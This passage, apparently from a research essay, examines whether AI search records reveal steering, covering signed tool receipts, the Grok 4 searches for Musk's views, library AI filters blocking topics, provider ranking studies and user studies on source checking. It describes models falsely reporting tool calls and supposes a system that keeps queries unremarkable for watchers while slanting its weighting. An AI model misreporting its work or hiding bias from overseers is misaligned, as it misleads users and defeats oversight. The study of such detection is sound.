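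An alternative is a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. Strauss and colleagues suggest hashing the page's address, which identifies where the page was but not what it contained. A hash of the page's text would reveal later changes, because even a small edit produces a different code, but nobody could recover the original text from it.

A complete record requires a saved copy, ideally of the exact text the model received. Li and Zhao's shortened extracts show what goes wrong when the copy is incomplete. Even a perfect copy shows only what the model could have used, which may be more than it did use. Copies also take up storage and may conflict with copyright or with search providers' bans on caching.

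Signatures can reveal whether someone has altered the record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software issues a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the request and the output. The software signs the main contents with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a search that didn't happen.

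Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed cases, 1,200 of them with an inserted error. Checking the answers against the receipts caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Each check took less than 15 milliseconds. Errors that models make on their own may be harder to catch than inserted ones.

The check for "nothing found" confirms the claim if the search returned no results, even if the query was badly worded. For example, a poor query about the risks of fasting might return nothing, and "I found no evidence of harm" would then pass.

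Basu's system fetches each cited address again when it can't observe an agent's tool calls, to check whether the page exists and matches the claim. This caught 78.4% of invented addresses. Even if a page loads today, the agent may never have opened it.

Such receipts guard against false statements by the model but offer little protection against the company that runs it. The company holds the secret key, so it could sign a false receipt or withhold a genuine one.

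A signature from the search provider would be stronger. The provider could sign the query, the time and the full result list with a private key and publish a matching public key, so that anyone could check the signature but not forge it. An AI company that bought searches from an outside provider then couldn't remove the 20 unfavourable pages from the fasting results without being detected. It could still hide an entire search, unless the provider numbered the searches for each answer so that a missing one left a gap. The protection would also be weaker at Google, because it runs both the model and the search engine.

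The signature also would not show that the ranking was fair, because a provider could place every favourable page above every unfavourable one and still sign that list truthfully.

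## Which kinds of steering show up in the record?

Even a complete, unaltered search record shows only some kinds of steering, depending on the stage at which the slant enters. Anyone can read a slanted query in the record, but a slanted judgement about which evidence matters most may leave no trace there, because the system can make it after the last search.

| Stage | Example with fasting | Where it would show | What leaves no mark |
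|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded queries | searching for "benefits of fasting" | list of queries | a neutral query from a model that already has an answer in mind |
| Queries never issued | no search for risks | a gap in the list of queries | the reason for the gap |
| Blocked domains | a medical publisher excluded | search settings, if the app shows them | the excluded pages |
| Provider's ranking | unfavourable trials near the bottom | order of the full result list | pages below the cut-off or missing from the index |
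| Choice of pages to open | only favourable pages opened | opened pages set against the full result list | the reason for each choice |
| Selective summary | a warning left out | saved text of the pages | the omission itself, if nobody saved the text |
| Weighting in the answer | blood sugar counted above safety | sometimes the wording of the answer | a standard that the answer doesn't state |

### Loaded queries

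A loaded query is worded so that its results favour one answer. "Benefits of intermittent fasting for diabetes" tends to bring up favourable pages, while "effects of intermittent fasting on diabetes" should bring up a wider mix. This is the easiest kind of steering to catch, because a reader needs to see only the query.

A query can also show that the model had an answer before it searched. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, Tay describes asking a model to find datasets through a library's search system. One of its searches named a specific dataset, ExecuComp. When Tay asked about datasets on audit reports, the model searched for one called Audit Analytics. He concluded that it already had the right answer and was only checking that the library had access.

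Searching for a source the model already recalls is a sensible way to find a dataset. On a disputed question it could be a problem, because a model that recalls one favourable trial of fasting might search for that trial and stop. The query would at least show the reader that the model searched for something specific.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

The clearest example of a query that reveals steering comes from Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The observation passed from a user called @micah_erfan through several others to Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, who told Simon Willison, an independent researcher who writes about language models.

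Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes testing the report. He paid $22.50 for a month's subscription and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt, with the prompt "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict ..." Grok displayed two searches, one of the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict" and one of X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Together they returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. Grok also displayed the comment that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", then answered "Israel".

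Willison published a link to the conversation, so readers could check the searches and the results for themselves.

Grok didn't do this every time. When the user @wasted_alpha asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". This user also found that replacing "who do you" with "who should one" could produce a very different result. When Willison tried the new wording, Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, then wrote a long answer with a table of arguments on both sides, although the prompt asked for one word. Willison mentions no search for Musk's views in that run.

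To see whether xAI had told Grok to consult Musk, Willison checked the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), which Grok would repeat on request. It included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and didn't mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because Grok had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

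Other experts were also guessing. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* quoted Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who suggested that Grok took "who do you support" to mean "who does xAI's leadership support". Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, thought the behaviour was "baked into the core of Grok" but said he didn't know how that could happen. xAI had not published a technical description of the model and didn't answer the reporter's questions.

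On 15 July xAI confirmed the behaviour and explained that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

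The record showed that Grok had searched for Musk's views when the user hadn't mentioned him. A search restricted to Musk's account is hard to explain as general research, and several people independently saw the same thing.

The record didn't prove that Musk's posts determined the answer, because Grok might have answered "Israel" anyway. To find out, someone would have to ask the question many times with and without the search for Musk and compare the answers.

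The record was even weaker evidence of motive. The displayed comment about "context" is the model's own account of its reasons. xAI's explanation is consistent with the effect of rewording the question, since "who should one support" doesn't ask for Grok's opinion. But xAI could also have produced the same queries by rewarding agreement with Musk during training, on purpose or by accident.

xAI's fixes may also have made any remaining influence harder to see. A separate change dealt with another fault, in which people asked Grok for its surname and it picked up a meme calling it "MechaHitler". As Willison reported, this change told Grok to rely on its own knowledge when a question concerned its identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching in those cases. xAI later added "even when asked". A question about which side Grok supports could count as one about its preferences. Grok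 would then answer without searching, and if its training had given it Musk's opinions, the search record would be empty.

### Searches that never happen

A missing query is harder to spot than a loaded one, because the reader has to know what a fair search would have included. Someone who takes insulin would probably notice if no query mentioned low blood sugar, but other readers might not.

Sometimes the whole search is missing. In March 2025 the library software company Ex Libris introduced an AI research assistant for Summon, a search system used by academic libraries. Within a week, librarians reported that the assistant returned errors for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre".

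*We Couldn't Generate an Answer for your Question* describes a wider test that Jay Singley, who works in a public high school library in North Carolina, ran in March and April. Singley modelled the test on Matthew Reidsma's audits of opaque search algorithms and found 13 more terms that failed, including "Rwandan genocide", "Armenian genocide", "lynching in the united states" and "covid data".

Ex Libris told librarians that its AI provider's safeguards had caused the first errors, and that neither Summon nor Primo, its other library search system, controlled those safeguards. It suggested searching with other words, such as "tulsa black wall street". McKissock (2025) reports in *When AI Shadowbans Research* that the cause was the content filter in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Changing the filter's settings fixed the problem.

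When a language model writes the query for a library search, a filter on the model can stop the search, as Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* explains for the Primo version. If the filter rejects the question, no query reaches the index, even if the index contains hundreds of relevant articles.

The search record would then be empty, which is useful only if it also includes the reason. Ex Libris's error message doesn't include it, and Primo's assistant shows the same words, "We couldn't generate an answer for your question", when a question has fewer than two words or fewer than ten characters.

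This makes later tests hard to interpret. Winona State University's *Research Assistant Tool in Primo* reports that on 24 September 2025 "Gaza War" still produced an error, while "War in Gaza" produced a summary. The length rule would explain this difference just as well as a filter on particular words, since "Gaza War" has eight characters, counting the space, and "War in Gaza" has 11. "COVID-19", which also failed in September, has eight characters too.

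Five of Singley's 13 terms, including "lynching" and "january 6", are also too short under the length rule in the current Primo manual, though that rule may not have applied to Summon in spring 2025. The rule can't explain why "Armenian genocide" failed. A user who sees the same message for both problems can't tell whether the system has blocked the topic or the question is too short.

Singley had a similar problem with *No Other Land*, an Oscar-winning documentary by Palestinian and Israeli filmmakers. Searches for most of the directors returned the error, and a search for one returned partial and inaccurate results. Singley couldn't tell whether a filter was blocking the searches or the index held little about the film.

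The filter could have steered students away from these topics, though nobody seems to have intended that. Singley, a librarian, was nearly certain that a student who saw the error would switch topics and probably not tell anyone. This was a prediction rather than a measurement, and Tay, who also documented the refusals, writes that he is not yet sure how serious the problem is. A fuller record could at least help with the diagnosis by stating that a filter had rejected the question before any search took place. The student could then take that information to a librarian.

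### Sites excluded before the search

A result list looks normal even when some domains are blocked. Primo's assistant doesn't search newspaper articles or any collections from Elsevier, JSTOR, DataCite or Condé Nast. It takes up to 30 results from the remaining sources and chooses five for its summary. A student who asks about fasting will therefore see five articles and no sign that the search excluded Elsevier, one of the largest publishers of medical journals.

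Ex Libris lists these exclusions in its manual, but few students are likely to read it. CARLI's *Primo VE Research Assistant*, an assessment by a group of Illinois academic libraries, notes that the limits "are not clear to users". The app could solve most of this problem by listing the exclusions above the results, though users would still have to search elsewhere for the missing publishers' work.

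Websites can also exclude themselves. *Synthetic Sources* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI systems, more often than sites containing misinformation do. The available pages could therefore be less reliable than the web as a whole, even if neither the AI company nor the search provider chose that.

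### The provider's ranking

The search provider decides which pages come first and how much of each page the model sees before opening it. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) measured how much this differs between three commercial search services. They gave an agent built on GPT-5.4 the same 100 difficult factual questions, instructions and page-opening tool with each service. Another AI model then judged whether each result contained enough to support the correct answer.

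| Number of questions, out of 100 | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Support visible before opening a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Support visible in the first search | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| Support visible in the top result of the first search | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| An extract contradicted the correct answer | 27 | 21 | 28 |

The services differed more than their totals of correct answers suggest. The agent could see supporting evidence on nearly twice as many questions with Brave as with either of the others, and Tavily put such evidence in the top position most often. The agent also got different questions right with different services. It answered 44 of the 100 correctly with at least one service, compared with 26 for the best single service. Some of that difference may be chance, because the agent answered each question only once per service.

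Brave's lead is partly due to the amount of text it supplied, since its results for a typical question were nearly three times as long as Firecrawl's. The reason for the lead matters little to a user whose model missed the evidence, but it affects what a record should contain. Two services could return the same page, one with an extract that answers the question and one without. A log of web addresses would be identical for both, so the record also needs to keep the extracts and their order.

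The experiment shows that a provider can change the evidence without changing the overall accuracy. It doesn't show that any of the services favours one side of a dispute, because its questions had single correct answers. Even a perfect result list omits any page that the provider ranked just below the cut-off or never indexed. To find such a page, the user would have to try another provider.

The results can also contain pages that are less independent than they look. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment. They then ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, which classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. The share was highest in answers about the environment.

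This figure depends on the detector, and an AI-generated page can be accurate. The larger concern is that such pages are cheap to produce. A company selling fasting plans could publish ten favourable articles on ten websites, and a user reading the result list would see ten separate sources. The user could then learn little about the evidence from the even split between 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable pages. The record would contain the addresses needed to investigate, but it would not show who had written the pages.

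### Opening and summarising pages

Li and Zhao found that models often fail to open useful pages, but this doesn't necessarily suggest bias. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, Brave showed extracts that supported the correct answer on 30 questions, and Tavily and Firecrawl each did so on 16. With each service, the agent opened a supporting page on only three of those questions. On some of the others, the extracts may have given it all it needed.

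A single unopened page is weak evidence of steering. A pattern would be stronger evidence, for example if the model regularly opened favourable pages low in the list and skipped unfavourable ones near the top. A user can check for this as long as the record keeps the order of the results.

Selective summary happens after the model has read a page, so the user needs the page's text to detect it. Primo's assistant makes this fairly easy because it writes its summary from the abstracts of five articles it chose, and lists all five with their abstracts, including any the summary doesn't use. A student can read an unused abstract in a minute and decide whether the summary should have mentioned it. The same check is harder with ordinary web pages because they are much longer and developers rarely receive the text that the model read.

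### The standard behind the answer

The search record is least able to show steering that comes from the standards a system uses to make recommendations. Two systems can read the same pages, report them accurately and still recommend different things because their standards differ.

Sharma and Suchdev found an example in their 36 comparisons of Microsoft and Alphabet. They asked for special attention to long-term growth in a third of the runs and to long-term resilience in another third, and gave no priority in the rest. In the growth runs, the OpenAI agent named a company with stronger prospects in four reports, and chose Microsoft each time after taking risk or predictability into account. The Anthropic agent named one in two reports, and chose Alphabet both times because it was growing faster. An investor who asked about growth could therefore get opposite answers from the two agents,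 each based on a reasonable meaning of "growth".

Someone who saw only the OpenAI agent's queries and sources would have struggled to tell whether the user had asked for a growth report or a resilience report. Pairs of its runs shared about 43% of their search words on average, whether or not the user's priority was the same. Nine documents, which it cited under all three conditions, accounted for 94% of its citations.

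The Anthropic agent left more evidence in the record. Four of its resilience reports judged the companies partly by their credit ratings, and in each of those runs it had searched for credit ratings and cited a page about them. One query, "Microsoft Alphabet credit rating AAA Moody's S&P 2025", already contained AAA, the top rating, which the report later gave Microsoft. Even here, Sharma and Suchdev caution that the record shows the same criterion at each step but doesn't show that the search caused the conclusion.

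The study ran each agent only six times per condition, so it could have missed small differences in the searches. It also compared queries by counting shared words, so it could have missed differences in meaning between similarly worded queries. But it cites another 2026 study, DRaligned, with a similar result. When DRaligned changed the user's circumstances, the differences were clearer in the agents' final recommendations than in their searches.

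The same thing could happen with the 40 pages on fasting. One answer might recommend fasting based on average blood sugar after twelve weeks, while another with an identical query list might advise against it based on episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

A careful reader can sometimes find the standard stated in the answer. Sharma and Suchdev suggest going further and letting users see and change the proposed criteria before the research starts. That would help with the criteria the system puts forward, but, as they acknowledge, the stated criteria may not include everything that influenced the judgement.

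### Why the unused results matter

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows how good a product is and can't lie about it but can leave things out. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) argues that a buyer should treat the seller's silence as bad news.

A simple game shows why. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and wants a receiver to guess as high as possible. The sender may reveal the number or stay silent, but can't state a false one. A sender with a 5 will reveal it. Silence then means that the number is 4 or lower, so a sender with a 4 will also reveal it to avoid being taken for someone with a lower number. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then to a 2. Only a sender with a 1 has nothing to gain by revealing it, so a receiver who follows the argument should guess 1 when the sender is silent.

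Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this prediction with a game of this kind in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021). Senders mostly revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. But many receivers were not sceptical enough, and on average they guessed too high when the sender stayed silent. Repeated feedback about the true numbers helped correct this.

A person reading an AI answer has a harder task than those receivers. The receivers knew that the sender had a number and which way the sender wanted them to guess, but the reader of an answer about fasting doesn't know how many pages the system found or whether the system leans in any direction. If the answer doesn't mention side effects, the search may have found none. If the system found some and left them out, the reader may never learn of it, and so gets no feedback that would teach scepticism.

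The full result list removes much of this uncertainty. Even a line such as "8 of 40 pages cited" would show readers that the search returned pages the answer didn't cite.

But Milgrom's conclusion applies only partly here. It assumes that disclosure costs the seller nothing, whereas an answer that discussed all 40 pages would be unreadable. A system has to leave most pages out, so a discarded result isn't necessarily bad news.

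### How unlikely are eight favourable pages?

In the fasting example, all eight cited pages come from the 20 favourable ones among the 40. If the system had picked eight pages at random, the probability of this would be

C(20,8) / C(40,8) = 125,970 / 76,904,685 ≈ 0.0016

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. That is about 1 in 610. A user who would have been just as suspicious of eight unfavourable pages should double the probability, to about 1 in 305.

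If the record also lists the 12 opened pages, the user can work out where the slant entered. Suppose the system opened eight favourable pages and four unfavourable ones, then cited all eight favourable pages and none of the others. Random choice would produce at least eight favourable pages out of 12 about 15% of the time, so the mix of opened pages is not unusual. But the chance of picking exactly those eight from the 12 at random is 1/C(12,8), or 1 in 495, which suggests that the system selected for favourable pages after opening them.

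Now suppose all 12 opened pages were favourable. If the system had chosen pages at random, the probability of this would be C(20,12)/C(40,12), about 1 in 44,000. The slant would have entered when the system chose which pages to open, and its choice of citations would have added no further slant.

These small probabilities rule out random choice, but no sensible system chooses at random. It should prefer better evidence, which may mostly be on one side. Suppose that ten of the 40 pages report randomised trials, that nine of these are favourable, and that the system picks its eight citations at random from the ten. The probability that all eight are favourable is then C(9,8)/C(10,8) = 9/45, or 20%, compared with 1 in 610 when it chooses at random from all 40 pages.

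The calculation also treats the 40 pages as separate pieces of evidence. If several of the favourable pages describe the same trial, choosing them together is much less surprising. Someone has to decide which pages count as favourable. A page reporting better blood sugar and more dizziness could go in either group, and moving a few such pages would change the result.

Anyone who looks through many records for bias may find a striking case that is only a coincidence. If 610 answers had their citations picked at random from pages split like these, about one would have eight favourable citations. A lean in the same direction across many questions, such as towards one company's products, would be much harder to dismiss as coincidence.

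The calculation gives an individual user a reason to look at the discarded pages, starting with the best unfavourable ones. If those are good trials, their omission from the answer needs an explanation.

### A system that expects readers

The checks so far assume that the system searches as it would if nobody were looking. A system that expects people to read its queries could keep them unremarkable. It could search for "intermittent fasting type 2 diabetes", add a query about risks, and then favour fasting when it weighed the evidence.

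Training could produce this without any plan to deceive, as with WebGPT's choice of references. If a company rewarded a model for search records that raters found balanced, the model could learn to produce balanced-looking queries without reaching fairer conclusions.

Showing users the full result list would make it harder for a system to hide a slant in its choice of pages. Unfavourable pages would appear in the list unless the system found queries that didn't return them, and those queries might look odd. A slant in how much weight the system gives each page would be easy to hide. The OpenAI agent that compared Microsoft and Alphabet used much the same queries and sources under every priority, even with no apparent reason to conceal anything. Grok's search exposed its slant by naming Musk, but a model that had learned his opinions in training could search for "Israel Palestine conflict"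 and give the same answer.

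## Do users look at what they are shown?

A search record exposes steering only to people who read it. Most research on this question covers only the sources an answer cites, not the full search record. People open very few of these sources. Some experiments also suggest that sources make an answer more convincing even when nobody opens them.

### How often people open a source

The best evidence about everyday behaviour concerns Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 unique Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. Most summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

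Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to those without.

Some of this difference could come from the searches themselves, because Google adds summaries more often to questions, which a short text may be enough to answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* by analysing the same data while allowing for the length and wording of each query and for each person's habits. The differences remained, but the researchers don't claim that the summaries caused them, because people weren't randomly assigned to see a summary.

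The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers counted a click only if the next page a person visited was one of the first three sources in the summary, so they missed anyone who expanded the list and clicked another. They also collected the summaries in April, and Google may have cited different pages in March. The figure covers trivial searches too, where nobody needs a source. But even if the true figure were three times as high, 97 visits in 100 would not lead to a cited source.

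Readers who never open the cited pages will miss errors. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split Google's AI summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The quality of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the summaries reported them. A reader who sees a respected hospital among the citations therefore learns little about whether the hospital's page supports the claim.

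Asking people to judge an answer's accuracy may not make them much more likely to look at its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The rates of hovering over sources and clicking on them were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate. Ouyang and Narechania suspect that the students relied on whether an answer sounded plausible. Twelve students are too few to give precise rates.

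The 21 experts in the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also clicked on few sources, although many of their questions came from their own fields. Fourteen complained that verifying the answers was extra work, and one called comparing notes with the website "an additional step which no one wants to do".

Each expert used one of three AI services. Bing Copilot showed details of a source when the user hovered over it, and its users said this helped them understand where information came from. But they clicked on the fewest sources, 0.76 per question, compared with 1.07 for YouChat and 1.29 for Perplexity. With only seven people per service, the difference could be chance, or the previews may have satisfied curiosity that would otherwise have led to a click.

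### Four ways of showing the same sources

*Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026) tested whether a different display would change how people use sources. The study had 372 participants, recruited through the recruitment site Prolific. Each wrote a short argumentative essay on universal health care, social media regulation or heritable gene editing, with help from an AI system that searched the web. Participants had to send the system at least four messages, write at least 50 words and cite at least four different sources. Before starting, they had to watch a video on how to open and check sources.

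He and Liu assigned each person at random to one of four displays. All four put numbered markers in the answer and offered the title, website and a short extract of each source.

- The collapsible list kept the details behind a button above the answer.
- The hover card showed them when the user moved the mouse over a marker.
- The footer listed them in full at the end of each answer.
- The aligned sidebar kept them beside the text, level with the claims they supported.

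The table gives averages per participant. The hovers include both the markers and the panels with the details.

| | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Aligned sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details visible from the start | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hovers over sources | 24 | 23 | 36 | 41 |
| Clicks to open a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total time reading sources | 69 seconds | 23 seconds | 41 seconds | 52 seconds |
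| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The median participant took about 23 minutes to complete the study, so reading sources took up roughly 2% to 5% of that time. The AI system showed each person about 26 citations over the session. Even with the collapsible list, which got the most clicks, people opened less than one source per message.

The typical participant probably read even less than these averages suggest. In every group, the standard deviation of reading time was about twice the average or more, which we would expect if a few people read a lot and many read little or nothing.

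Participants also cited sources they hadn't opened. People with the hover card had to cite at least four sources but opened only 1.2 on average, so as a group they opened at most about a third of what they cited. For the rest, they had seen at most a title and an extract.

About 61% of participants stopped after the fourth message, the minimum the task allowed. They were paid and probably wanted to finish, but people who ask a quick question at home also want to finish quickly.

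The display affected how people worked. With the sidebar, participants who had just been writing turned to the sources next 52% of the time, compared with 32% for the collapsible list. With the footer, they cited fewer sources after the fourth message, perhaps because the earlier lists were by then far up the page.

The display had no significant effect on how transparent or trustworthy people found the system. He and Liu conclude that designers can make sources more prominent without losing users' trust. This conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because an experiment with about 93 people per group can miss a modest difference. Every group also had access to sources, so the experiment doesn't show how trust would change if an app displayed none.

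He and Liu then used GPT-5.1 to score the essays on six critical-thinking skills, such as combining several sources and answering counterarguments. The sidebar's effect depended on how many citations the AI system gave. Compared with the collapsible list, the estimated difference in overall score was

−0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations

With five citations the sidebar group would score 0.26 lower, and with 30 it would score 0.24 higher. The two groups would score the same at 18 citations, but because the published figures are rounded, the true point could be from about 14 to 24. He and Liu suggest that a sidebar divides people's attention when there is little to keep track of, but serves as an extra memory when there is a lot.

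This is encouraging for search records, which contain far more than 18 items, but it is not strong evidence. He and Liu randomised the display but not the number of citations, which could depend on what people asked. The essays averaged only 119 to 135 words, which leaves little room to show critical thinking. He and Liu cite earlier work in which a language model's scores were about as reliable as human experts' scores, but a model might still favour essays just for mentioning more sources.

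The sidebar also showed only cited sources, not queries or discarded results. In the fasting example, 32 of the 40 pages support no sentence in the answer, so a sidebar would have no sentence to align them with. Reading just the 40 titles at two seconds each would take 80 seconds, longer than any group's average time reading sources.

### What citations do when nobody checks them

An unread list of sources could do harm if people trusted an answer more because the list was there.

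In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one citation or five.

Each citation appeared only as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. Some participants saw addresses from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, while others saw random addresses taken from earlier participants' questions.

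Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five was not significant. After allowing for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, a small effect of about a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings.

Ding and colleagues also report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Compared with no citations, that leaves a gain of

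0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points

and they don't report whether this gain is statistically significant. Their analysis also treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. This probably makes all the estimates look more certain than they are.

Trust was lower with random citations, probably in part because of which people happened to be in each group. Participants hovered over citations in fewer than 10% of answers. Without hovering, they saw only a number and couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one. For the answers where they did hover to account for the whole average drop of 0.27, trust in them would have had to fall by an average of almost three points, but trust in the ones with random citations still averaged 7.55.

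The comparison between answers with and without citations is more dependable. People rated answers with numbered citations slightly higher, and about nine times in ten they didn't look at what was cited.

Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less. Each extra point of trust was associated with a drop of 0.058 in checking, which the researchers say was coded as 0 or 1. Checking meant only hovering over a citation number to see the address, so the measure may include people whose mouse happened to cross one.

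Participants decided for themselves whether to check, so doubt may have led them to check, or checking may have made them doubtful. Ding and colleagues favour the first explanation. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work suggests that trusting someone involves monitoring them less.

### Why a visible search can be convincing

A search record might affect trust more than a few numbers do, because it shows the system at work. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton of Harvard Business School studied this kind of effect long before AI answers became common.

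In the first experiment in *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) asked 266 people to search for the same trip on an imitation travel website. Everyone got the same flight results, some at once and others after a wait of between 10 and 60 seconds. Half of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while the other half also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far.

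Participants then answered four questions about the service, including whether it was of high quality and what they would pay for it. Those who had watched the search rated the service's value at an average of 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who had seen only the bar. The visible search scored higher at every waiting time.

In the second experiment, 118 people used two rival sites that returned the same flights, one instantly and the other slowly. The table shows how many preferred the slow site.

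| Wait on the slow site | Search visible | Progress bar only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Most people chose to wait for identical results if they could watch the search. Buell and Norton's explanation is that people believe the service has worked hard for them and feel they owe it something in return.

The fasting example shows how the same thing could happen with an AI answer. While the user waits, the app displays five queries and a count of 40 pages found. The user concludes that the search was thorough and would have turned up any serious risk, and so trusts the answer more without having opened a page. A slanted search would gain the same trust, because five loaded queries look like as much work as five fair ones.

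Even a line such as "8 of 40 pages cited" might lead a reader to assume that the system carefully chose the best eight, rather than to ask about the other 32.

This is an inference from travel websites, where people judged the value of a service rather than the truth of an answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment closer to AI answers. Participants made decisions with advice from an AI system, and some also saw its reasoning. In one phase, they had relevant information that they knew the system lacked, so they had good reason to depart from its advice.

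But seeing the reasoning made people agree with the AI system more often. Agreement rose from 77.3% without reasoning to 81.3% with a brief version and 81.7% with an extensive one. The extra detail made almost no difference, so people may have responded mainly to being shown any reasoning at all.

There is some evidence against such an effect. He and Liu's more visible displays did not earn significantly more trust than the less visible ones. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study, 13 of the 21 experts noticed that the AI services listed more sources than they used. These experts felt that this created a false impression of thoroughness, and they trusted the services less for it. But they were examining the answers closely in a research session, which few people do at home. A long list may still impress people who only glance at it.

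None of these experiments compared an answer shown with its search record to the same answer shown without it, so we can't estimate the size of the effect from them. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the size matters. Suppose 70 of 100 readers believe a slanted answer, and displaying the record raises this to 74 before anyone reads it, a rise similar to the one in the reasoning experiment. If 10% of those 74 then read the record and half of them spot the slant, about four people change their minds, leaving about 70 believers, the same as without the record.

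In this example, the record reduces false belief only if

share who read it × share of readers who spot the slant > 4/74, or about 5%

If 30% read the record instead of 10%, about 11 people would change their minds, leaving 63 believers. Whether the same record is useless or valuable in an app could therefore depend on how often users open it.

### Is occasional checking enough?

Defenders of showing the searches can reply that people don't need to check every answer. A slanted answer about fasting does little harm to someone who is merely curious, but it could seriously harm someone who takes insulin and plans to skip meals. That person might gladly spend ten minutes on the results, and a click rate of 1% across all Google searches doesn't show whether they would.

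Ding and colleagues' data offer some support for this reply. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), but 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) checked at least once. If every participant had been equally likely to check each answer, about 64% would have checked at least once in ten questions. Checking was therefore concentrated in a minority, who checked an average of 2.3 answers each.

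Men, liberals and people living in cities checked more than others. People who saw five citations were more likely to check at least once than people who saw one (58% against 25%), although a mouse is also more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers by accident. Participants checked about as often at the end of the session as at the start.

The reply depends on people checking when it matters, but Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between political, factual and complex questions.

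Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that people clicked on and hovered over far more sources when a question went against their own view. They first asked participants for their opinions on public debates, then had them search with questions that assumed either their own view or the opposite one. For example, someone who thought that zoos should exist might have to ask why they should not. On average, participants clicked on 1.72 sources and hovered over 2.95 when the question went against their view, compared with 0.48 and 1.08 when it matched.

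This pattern makes some steering harder to catch. In that study, the AI services tended to answer in the direction the question implied, so people who asked a question that matched their own view would often get an answer that agreed with them, and they checked those answers least. A person with diabetes who hopes that fasting works is therefore probably least likely to check an answer slanted in favour of fasting.

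None of these experiments varied the consequences of a wrong answer for the user. Ding and colleagues paid people two dollars whatever they asked, and He and Liu's participants wrote essays they had no further use for. People may well check more before a medical decision.

But users have to know that the stakes are high. Someone who takes insulin may not know that fasting can cause dangerously low blood sugar. A slanted answer could leave out the warning that a fair one would give, and the user would then have less reason to check.

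Occasional checking would protect people better if discovering one bad answer made them more careful with later ones. Ding and colleagues found no significant drop in trust in the next few answers among people who had checked a random citation. The group was small, though, and its members may have thought an irrelevant web address was a technical fault. Evidence of a slanted search might reduce trust more. If it doesn't, each check protects the user from only one bad answer.

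People who check only occasionally also need the search record to be available when they start to doubt an answer. That may be days later, for example when a doctor questions the plan to fast. By then, Microsoft 365 Copilot would no longer show the queries.

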